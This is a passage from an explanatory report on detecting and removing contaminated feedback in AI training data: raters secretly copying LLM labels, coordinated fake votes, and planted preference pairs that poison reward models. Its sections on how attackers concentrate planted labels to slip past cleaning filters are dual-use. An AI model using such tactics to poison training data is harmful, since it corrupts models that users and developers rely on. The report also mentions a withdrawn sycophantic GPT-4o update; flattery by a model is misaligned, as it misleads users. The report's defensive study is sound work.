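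Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, test whether a rater's labels share any information with other people's labels that the model's labels don't already provide. Their method groups comparisons by the label the model gave. Within each group, it measures how often the rater and another person agree on the same comparison, then subtracts how often the rater's choice on one comparison matches the other person's choice on a different one.

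Suppose the model chose answer A in every comparison in a group, but people chose A only 70% of the time because the model had missed some faults. Two honest raters might agree on 80% of these comparisons. Their choices on two different comparisons would match by chance 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, so an honest rater scores 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. A rater who copies the model always chooses A, which matches other people's choices 70% of the time on both the same comparison and different ones, so the copier scores 0.70 − 0.70 = 0. Someone who clicks at random also scores about zero.

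The team tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of AI answers, each labelled by two ordinary workers and two experts. They replaced some workers with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, chose at random or nearly always gave the most common label. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen original worker scores better than a randomly chosen cheater, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The method averaged 0.85, compared with 0.65 for counting agreements between raters and 0.70 for the best existing alternatives.

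An AUC of 0.85 is useful for deciding whose work to review, but not for dismissing people. Some of the original workers scored below the average cheater. They may have cheated too, or their comparisons may have been unusually difficult. The method could also penalise an honest rater with unusual tastes, because it rewards agreement with other people.

The method works best when the developer uses the same model as the cheaters, but the developer may not know which model that is. It also needs several people to label each comparison, which makes the data more expensive. The simulated cheaters who used GPT-4 copied it on every task. Zhang and colleagues warn that a rater who forms their own opinion and then mixes it with the model's may be detectable only if the developer can verify many of the answers. One rater quoted by HuffPost Greece began by using AI just to check her work for mistakes,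 and later put everything through it.

### How little a click reveals

AI use is harder to detect when raters choose between two answers than when they write text. A 100-word summary involves many choices of wording, and in tests in 2023 a classifier could tell ChatGPT's summaries from people's with 97% to 99% accuracy. A rater who clicks on one of two answers leaves only a single choice to examine, which an honest person could easily have made too.

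Suppose 10% of raters copy their answers from a certain model. Their answers match the developer's own run of that model 97% of the time, while honest raters' answers match it 75% of the time. One match raises the odds that a rater is copying by a factor of only 0.97/0.75, or 1.29. After ten matches in a row, the probability that the rater is copying is about 59%, and after 20 it is 95%. But a single mismatch reduces the odds by a factor of about eight, cancelling roughly eight matches. A rater who copies could therefore avoid detection by occasionally disagreeing with the model.

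The calculation also assumes that all honest raters agree with the model equally often. A careful rater who agrees with it 90% of the time would be much harder to distinguish from one who copies it.

Asking raters to explain some of their choices would provide more evidence, though text is less revealing than it was in 2023. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) tested existing detectors of AI-written text on survey answers from AI agents imitating particular people, and the detectors failed. A method that looked for answers more regular than people's raised the AUC by 0.14 over the best existing detector. It needs several written answers from each person and works less well with fewer.

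OpenAI's contractors work under similar limits. An internal document obtained by Cox forbids reviewers to use AI detection tools, which it calls unreliable, and instructs them to judge the overall pattern. It also forbids them to tell raters why they are under suspicion, since that would help cheaters hide, but withholding the reason makes it difficult for honest raters to defend themselves.

### When developers use AI labels on purpose

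Many developers already use language models to label preference data, so objecting when raters do the same may seem odd. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on a family of reward models, describes giving language models nearly the same guidelines that its human annotators received, plus up to eight labelled examples. AI can also do the work well. In the Prolific study, the summaries that the classifier labelled as AI-written kept 40% of the important keywords, compared with 31% for the human ones.

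A developer that openly uses AI to label data knows which labels came from which model. It can choose the model, compare the model's labels with people's, and give the model's labels less weight where they are poor. It can't do this when paid raters submit AI labels as their own, and it also pays human wages for labels it could have generated more cheaply itself.

Hidden AI use can also make an automatic rater seem to agree with people more than it does. Suppose the automatic rater agrees with people 75% of the time. The developer checks it against labels from paid raters, but 30% of those labels secretly come from the same model and agree with it 97% of the time. The measured agreement is 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 97%, or about 82%. The developer would overestimate the automatic rater and might rely on people even less. This is a practical problem because companies do train such systems on raters'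 work. Slashdot, quoting WIRED, reports that the contractor GlobalLogic seems to be using its human raters to train a system that could automatically rate the answers of Google's AI.

Much of the press coverage warns of model collapse, in which models trained on AI-generated text become steadily worse. According to HuffPost Greece, Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told New Scientist that this is a worst case and probably isn't happening, because even 10% human data can prevent it. That is somewhat reassuring about training text, but if people supplied only 10% of the labels, the other 90% would still not be an independent check on a model.

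A developer could let raters use AI if they declared it, and then treat those labels as coming from the model. Mercor told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task, which gives raters a strong reason to hide their AI use. Of the 44 researchers in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* who had noticed AI-generated responses, only one had explicitly allowed workers to use AI.

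## Removing contaminated feedback before training

A detector only flags suspicious feedback, so the developer still has to decide which of it to act on, and whether to delete it, limit its influence or hold it back. If the developer acts too cautiously, fake votes stay in the training data, but acting too broadly throws away honest preferences that the model could have learned from.

### What to act on

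The narrowest option is to remove individual ratings. This suits hijacked accounts, which also contain their owners' genuine feedback. Facebook took this approach with the accounts CopyCatch caught. But a single rating often gives a detector very little evidence.

Removing a whole account makes sense when no genuine user is behind it. This also gets rid of the ordinary-looking ratings the operator added as cover. But mistakes do more harm, because a wrongly flagged user loses all their influence on the training data.

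Acting on a whole cluster of accounts catches operators who keep each account within normal limits, as well as accounts that have hardly voted. But if a cluster is wrong, acting on it can remove feedback from hundreds of real people who happen to share a hobby or an employer.

The broadest option is to drop an item along with all its feedback. A developer can do this even when the data doesn't show who voted, as with Reddit scores. However, attackers can then get a competitor's item deleted by buying obviously fake votes for it.

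Dropping items can also reduce accuracy. *Generate What You Can Trust* (2026) describes a test on three datasets containing misinformation, in which researchers deleted every interaction with a low-credibility item before training a recommender system. That system was 14% to 24% less accurate than the paper's own method, because the deleted interactions also showed which topics people liked. Those users were interested in the misleading items, so the loss should be smaller for items whose popularity is mostly fake.

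### Deleting, capping and weighting

Deleting flagged votes removes the fake ones completely, but it also removes every genuine vote flagged by mistake, so it works best when the detector's precision is high.

A cap limits how many of each account's votes count, and it doesn't require a detector. Suppose 2,000 genuine accounts each vote once between two models, and 60% choose model A. An operator uses 20 linked accounts to cast 50 votes each for model B. The fake accounts are about 1% of the total but supply a third of the votes.

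| Treatment | Votes for A | Votes for B | A's share | Bradley–Terry score gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 1,800 | 40.0% | −0.41 |
| Cap of five votes per account | 1,200 | 900 | 57.1% | 0.29 |
| Cluster counted as one account, same cap | 1,200 | 805 | 59.9% | 0.40 |
| Fake votes deleted | 1,200 | 800 | 60.0% | 0.41 |
| Fake votes flipped | 2,200 | 800 | 73.3% | 1.01 |

The score gap is the natural logarithm of A's votes divided by B's. Without cleaning, B leads by the margin A should have. The cap alone gives A the lead again, and counting the linked accounts as one almost restores the result from genuine votes. Flipping the fake votes overcorrects badly, because it adds 1,000 votes for A that nobody cast.

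The cap removes no genuine votes here because each genuine account votes only once. On a real service, the most active users can supply a large share of the data. If 100 of them cast 20 genuine votes each, a cap of five votes per account would discard 1,500 of them.

Caps also fail against an operator with many accounts. If the 1,000 fake votes came from 1,000 accounts instead of 20, the cap would remove none of them, and A's share would stay at 40%. If a cluster detector then found 900 of those accounts and the cap treated them as one account, 105 fake votes would remain and A's share would rise to 57.0%.

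Clustering mistakes can do similar damage. Suppose there are no fake votes, but the detector wrongly merges 200 genuine accounts, 80% of which prefer A. If the merged group gets only five votes, A's share falls from 60% to 57.8%. This error is nearly as large as the one with 20 fake accounts and a simple cap.

Weighting is a compromise for doubtful cases. The developer gives each vote a weight w between 0 and 1 and multiplies its training penalty by that weight:

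penalty = −w × ln P(chosen answer beats rejected answer)

A vote with a weight of 0.1 has a tenth of the usual effect on training. One approach sets each vote's weight, w, to the estimated probability that the vote is genuine. However, small weights can add up. If the detector rates each of the 1,000 fake votes 90% likely to be fake, together they still count as 100 votes, and A's share is 57.1%, the same as with the cap. Limiting a cluster's total weight is therefore better than judging each of its votes separately.

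### Holding feedback back

Some detectors are too slow for a short training cycle like Cursor's. SynchroTrap, for example, grouped accounts only about once a week. A developer with such a cycle could train only on feedback that is at least a week old, so that the detector can check it first, but this would delay the model's training on new problems by a week.

The developer could reduce the delay by releasing feedback from long-standing accounts immediately and holding back only feedback from new ones. But attackers can buy old accounts, and newcomers may want different things from experienced users. Alternatively, the developer could delay feedback only for items whose popularity has suddenly jumped, but this would miss campaigns that raise popularity gradually.

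### Why to keep flagged data

Storing flagged feedback separately, where the training software cannot read it, is safer than permanently deleting it because the developer can still correct the detector's mistakes. For example, if a review finds that the detector had been flagging people who share an office network, the developer can restore their votes.

Earlier records can also strengthen the case against a group that was at first too small to act on.

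For each piece of flagged feedback, the log should include the original record, the detector's version and score, the reason for the flag and the action taken. It should also list the feedback used in each training run. Without that list, a developer who discovers a campaign in June cannot tell whether the model released in April was trained on the campaign's feedback.

These logs contain information about people who may have done nothing wrong. The developer should therefore restrict access to the logs and delete them after a fixed period, even though deletion will occasionally destroy useful evidence.

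### Repairing a trained model

If a developer discovers contamination after training, the quickest fix is to return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update. This also discards whatever else the new version had learned. Retraining from a point before the contaminated data was introduced is more thorough but costs more. If the fake votes went into a reward model, the developer has to retrain both the reward model and the language model trained with it.

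Researchers have looked for cheaper repairs. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Rectification for Sequential Recommender Systems Under Fake Orders*, tackle fake purchases hidden in real customers' histories, where removing the customers would delete their genuine purchases too. Their method looks for orders that fit poorly with both the customer's buying pattern and the product descriptions. It then estimates how much each suspicious order has harmed the model:

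influence = −gᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L

Here ∇L is the gradient of the training penalty for the suspicious order, and g is the average gradient for a set of orders known to be clean. H is a matrix that describes how the penalty curves as the model's parameters change. A positive value means the model would predict the clean orders better if it were trained without the suspicious one.

The method undoes only orders with positive values. It trains the model in reverse on those orders, which makes the model less likely to predict them, and takes smaller ordinary training steps on clean data to limit side effects. Qin and colleagues found that some fake orders improved the model, much as extra training examples would. On datasets of films, beauty products and local businesses, they report that the method gives better recommendations and needs less computation than existing repair methods.

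This test of harm could miss the fake orders that matter most to a dishonest seller. A fake order might promote one product without making the model's predictions worse on average, and the method would then keep it. The developer also needs a clean set of orders, which may be hard to obtain if nobody noticed the fraud for months.

Repairing a model is harder still when the developer does not know what it has learned. In *The Alignment Illusion*, a study of image generators, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out that methods for erasing a concept from a model require someone to identify it first. Erasing the concept may also make the images worse.

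### Removing fake users from recommender systems

Recommender systems allow some of the most direct tests of removal, because researchers can plant fake users and measure the effect of removing them. Mehta and Nejdl developed a well-known early detector of fake users that uses principal component analysis to find a few broad patterns that explain most of the variation in a table of ratings. Fake profiles tend to resemble one another but contribute little to the patterns that genuine users share, so the method flags the users who contribute least.

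In *SemanticShield*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared this detector with newer ones on data about films, news articles and clothing. For each of six kinds of attack, they added fake users equal to 1% of the number of genuine ones, with each group of fakes promoting five items. Their own detector first selects users who are unusually similar to someone else or who choose many unpopular items. A small language model then reads the titles and descriptions of the items each suspect chose and judges whether a real person would have picked that combination.

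| Data | Mehta and Nejdl: fakes caught | Mehta and Nejdl: genuine users flagged | SemanticShield: fakes caught | SemanticShield: genuine users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 21% | 17% | 100% | 0.07% |
| News | 34% | 44% | 99.4% | 0.24% |
| Clothing | 26% | 32% | 99.7% | 0.51% |

The older method flagged genuine users more often than fake ones on the news and clothing data. On the film data, it caught 75% of the fake users in one early type of attack but none in the four more recent types.

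The new detector, SemanticShield, did much better but still made mistakes. In the clothing data, which had 10,560 genuine users and about 106 fake ones, it would catch nearly all the fakes but also flag about 54 genuine users, a third of everyone it removed. The team had trained its language model on examples of the same six attacks. SemanticShield also caught at least 96% of the fake users in two attacks that were not in its training data, but neither was designed to fool it.

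The team then measured recommendation quality before and after cleaning, apparently by retraining without the flagged users. Its main measure was how often an item that a user really chose appeared among 50 recommendations. For clothing, this was 2.573% with clean data, 2.468% with the fake users and 2.550% after cleaning. Cleaning therefore recovered

(2.550 − 2.468) / (2.573 − 2.468) = 0.78

or 78% of the loss. For films it recovered about half. For news, the attack had barely changed the result, and cleaning lowered it very slightly further.

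These figures do not show whether cleaning stopped the attack. The fake users were meant to promote five items, which an attack can do without affecting average quality much. A better measure would be how often the system recommended those five items before the attack, during it and after the cleaning.

### Cleaning preference data

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data for language models. They applied each method to four public datasets, trained the same model on the cleaned and original versions, and compared the resulting answers. The main tests used Llama3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and DPO, which trains directly on pairs of answers.

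The most successful method used six publicly available reward models as judges. If more than half of them gave the rejected answer a higher score than the chosen one, the method removed the pair. Another version kept the pair but flipped its label. The team also tried using a single language model, GPT-4o, as the judge. A separate reward model then scored the trained models' answers, and higher scores are better:

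| Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Six judges, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Six judges, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| One judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| One judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |

Removing pairs worked better than flipping them in all of these comparisons. To find out why, the team read 50 of the pairs that the six judges had flagged in HelpSteer2. Many had a poor prompt, such as a greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them. Neither answer to such a prompt is worth imitating, so reversing the label does not help. Some of the other labels were already correct, and flipping made them wrong.

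Six judges did better than GPT-4o alone on all four datasets when the method removed pairs, but when it flipped labels, they did better on three and much worse on PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4o had to pick one answer even when both were equally bad, so its choice often matched the recorded label by chance, and the method kept the pair. The six models were more likely to split their votes, so the method dropped more of these pairs.

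These results call for caution because the scores come from a reward model, which may share some of the judges' preferences. If the reward model and the judges all favor long answers, removing pairs in which people preferred the shorter one would raise the score even if people liked the new model less. People and GPT-4o gave similar verdicts in the team's check, but it covered only 50 examples.

Small changes to the rule could also have large effects. Removing only the pairs that all six judges considered wrong deleted fewer pairs but gave worse results than no cleaning on three of the four datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the score fell to 3.27. It is hard to see why removing the clearest errors would do so much harm, so some of the differences may come from unstable training.

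The six-judge method worked fairly well with other training methods, raising the average score in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training method. But with four other base models, it lowered the score in 5 of 16 cases.

The best amount to remove is unclear. Yeh and Li tested two methods that delete a fixed share of the data and suggest that 20% to 30% works best. But on UltraFeedback, scores fell as one of those methods removed more data, from 3.99 at 10% to 3.73 at 40%. Every result was below the 4.11 achieved without cleaning. A developer should probably test several amounts instead of relying on a general rule.

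None of this shows how well the methods would remove automated engagement. The datasets contained ordinary disagreements and mistakes, and nobody knew which labels were wrong, so the team could not measure recall or false positives.

### Why planted feedback can survive cleaning

Duan and colleagues tested six statistical detectors on preference data for image generators. They had added misleading pairs of images to the data themselves, usually at 2% of the total, so they knew which pairs were bad. When the threshold allowed 5% of clean pairs to be flagged, the two detectors based on reward scores caught 8.6% and 4.5% of the planted pairs. Choosing pairs at random would have caught 5%. The best detector, which looked for unusual images, caught 23.8%, though this may be partly because the planted and clean images came from different image generators.

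Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs, of which 200 are planted, and uses the detector that catches 8.6% of planted pairs. The detector would remove about 17 planted pairs and 490 genuine ones, reducing contamination only from 2% to 1.93%. The best detector would reduce it to 1.6%, but would also remove 490 genuine pairs.

The planted pairs were hard to find because their labels looked reasonable. When people judged some of them without knowing their origin, the majority agreed with the intended label in 92% of cases, and they marked fewer than 1% as suspicious. A cleaning method that looks for labels most people would reject will keep such pairs.

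Methods designed for random errors also assume that the errors are scattered. If errors are independent, honest labels on similar answers usually outnumber them, which makes the errors stand out. But an attacker can concentrate planted labels on a subject with few honest ones. If 80 of a dataset's 100 pairs about an obscure product are planted, a reward model trained on the dataset will learn to predict the planted labels. A developer who then deletes the labels to which the model gives the lowest probability is most likely to delete the 20 honest ones.

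Reward models trained on other data would avoid that problem. But their training data may include nothing about the product, in which case their votes would be little better than guesses.

The share of bad labels is a poor guide to the harm they can do. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small reward model on about 102,000 pairs and measured how well it recognised safe answers. Flipping a random 5% of the labels barely changed its safety score, which went from 92.3 to 92.8. When the team flipped the 5% that contributed most to safe behaviour, the score fell to 71.8. The model's score for ordinary chat rose slightly, so a general test would not have revealed the problem.

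The same team improved the safety score to 94.2 by removing the 4% of pairs that its method rated worst for safety. Removing random pairs gave scores between 91.2 and 93.0, so the improvement is probably real but small.

An outsider can get a similar advantage by choosing which subjects to target, as the simulated attacker did in *LLM Hypnosis*.

Account and timing records help because they do not depend on whether a label looks reasonable. Suppose 2% of the pairs in a dataset are planted, and 60% of the planted pairs but only 1% of the genuine ones come from accounts that acted in lockstep. A pair from one of those accounts then has a 55% chance of being planted. If the 8.6% detector also flags it, and the two signals are independent, the chance rises to 68%. The detector's flag alone would raise the chance only from 2% to 3.4%.

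Annotators' voting records aren't always enough to detect an attack, though. In one scenario that Duan and colleagues studied, an attacker supplies the images and honest annotators choose between them, so the voting records would look normal. A developer would need to know who submitted the images, and whether several contributors kept submitting similar ones.

### Training methods that tolerate bad labels

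Instead of finding bad labels, a developer can use a training method that allows for them. A simple version works on vote shares. If each vote has the same independent probability ε of being recorded the wrong way round, then

true share = (observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose 60% of people prefer A and 10% of votes are recorded wrongly. A's observed share will be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%. The formula gives (0.58 − 0.1)/0.8 = 60%, the true share.

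Robust DPO, or rDPO, applies the same idea to pairs of answers. If L is the ordinary DPO penalty, the corrected penalty is

[(1 − ε) × L(recorded preference) − ε × L(opposite preference)] / (1 − 2ε)

On average, the subtracted term cancels the effect of the wrong labels. The method works without identifying those labels, but it requires a reasonable estimate of ε. It also assumes that a label for A is as likely to be wrong as a label for B.

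Coordinated votes break that assumption because they all favor the same option. In the earlier example, fake votes for B reduced A's share from a true 60% to an observed 40%. With ε set to 10%, the formula lowers it further, to 37.5%. If the developer correctly estimates that a third of the votes are fake and uses that as ε, the result is 20%. The error grows because the formula treats B, the observed winner, as the real winner and increases its lead.

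A formula that assumes all the fake votes favour one option would work better here. If the developer knows that a third of the votes are fake and that all of them favour B, dividing A's observed share of 40% by two thirds gives the correct 60%. But the developer would have to do most of the work of detecting the fraud to learn those two facts.

Duan and colleagues similarly criticise many methods for making reward models more robust, because most assume that feedback is noisy, not deliberately misleading. Penalising extreme scores may weaken a preference that an attacker has planted, but the reward model can still learn it, and further training can strengthen it. Some methods do allow for deliberately misleading feedback, but their guarantees hold only if the amount stays below a set limit.

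Noise-tolerant training may not replace cleaning even for ordinary errors. In the benchmark by Yeh and Li, removing the pairs that most of the six judges rejected raised rDPO's average score on all four datasets, including from 4.24 to 5.39 on Anthropic-HH. Ordinary DPO without any cleaning scored 6.00 on that dataset. Yeh and Li did not try to find the best settings for each training method, so this comparison does not prove that rDPO is worse.

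### Whose preferences a filter removes

Cleaning can change the preferences recorded in the data, even when every removed rating looks unreliable. The consistency filter that Ghafouri and colleagues tested favoured stricter raters and changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, so a model trained on the remaining labels might refuse more requests.

The filter removed more than a few careless people. In PRISM, one of the two datasets the team examined, the typical annotator gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar pairs of examples they had rated. The team counted scores as conflicting if they differed by at least 15 points out of 100. A strict consistency rule would therefore exclude much of the workforce.

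Inconsistency can also have different causes. The team classified 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to exactly the same answer. In 25 of them, there was probably no real preference to measure, for example because the answer was just a greeting. In another 14, the rater seemed to have weighed good arguments differently each time. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

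The team suggests excluding the first kind of rating or giving it less weight, and treating the second as weak evidence. This would preserve more opinions than removing everyone who changes their mind, but it requires repeated questions, which most preference datasets lack.

Filters for automated engagement can also disproportionately remove certain groups, such as fans of the same broadcast or people who often vote against the favourite. The developer should therefore compare the people a filter removes with those it keeps by language, region and length of membership. The comparison should also include how they voted on the same items, because a demographic check alone can miss a shift in opinion.

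Fake accounts are expected to vote differently from real ones, so a large difference in votes between the removed and remaining accounts does not prove that the filter is biased. The developer can examine how the votes differ to look for the cause. Fraud is a likely explanation if the removed accounts favoured one company's product, but if they preferred shorter answers on every subject, the filter may have removed real users who were in a hurry.

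### Testing a cleaning step

Nobody knows which ratings in a real dataset are fake, so the most informative test is to plant some fake ones. *Neighborhood-Aware Unlearning for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a good design for this. Fake users equal to 1% of the real ones, or about 200 to 360 per dataset, were added to three product datasets. Each fake user interacted once with the product being promoted and otherwise with popular products. The promoted product was unpopular, moderately popular or very popular. Five random variations for each dataset and popularity level made 45 attacks.

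For every attack, the researchers trained one model on the contaminated data and another on data without the fake users. They then tried to remove the fake users' influence from the first model and measured how closely its recommendations matched those of the second. Their aim was to repair a model after training, but a developer can test a cleaning step in much the same way, using a copy of the data so that the fake votes never reach the live service. It would help to train five models:

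1. One on the original data.
2. One on the original data plus the planted feedback.
3. One on the contaminated data after cleaning.
4. One on the original data after the same cleaning.
5. One on the contaminated data after removing the same amount at random.

Comparing the first three models shows how much of the damage the cleaning undid. The fourth shows what harm the cleaning does when there is no attack, including any change in whose preferences the model follows. The fifth shows whether the filter did better than simply training on less data.

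The developer should measure what the attack was meant to change, such as how often the model repeats a planted claim or recommends a promoted product. In the voting example, the fake votes lowered A's share from 60% to 40%. The cap undid 86% of that change, and counting the cluster as one account undid 99%. The developer should also check general quality scores, but these can be good even while the attack is still working.

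Researchers should also train each model several times, because results vary by chance. In the study by Shi and colleagues, removing a random 8% of the data raised the safety score by half a point, and removing a random 10% lowered it by a point, so a half-point gain from a new filter would be weak evidence that the filter works.

The test has two weaknesses. The original data may already contain fake feedback, so matching the first model does not guarantee a clean result. The planted feedback also reflects what the testers think an attacker would do, so a filter designed by the same people can easily pass. One team could plant the feedback without telling the team that runs the detector, and vary the number of accounts, the timing and the subjects. At least one attack should be slow and small, since most of the detectors described above would miss attacks of that kind.
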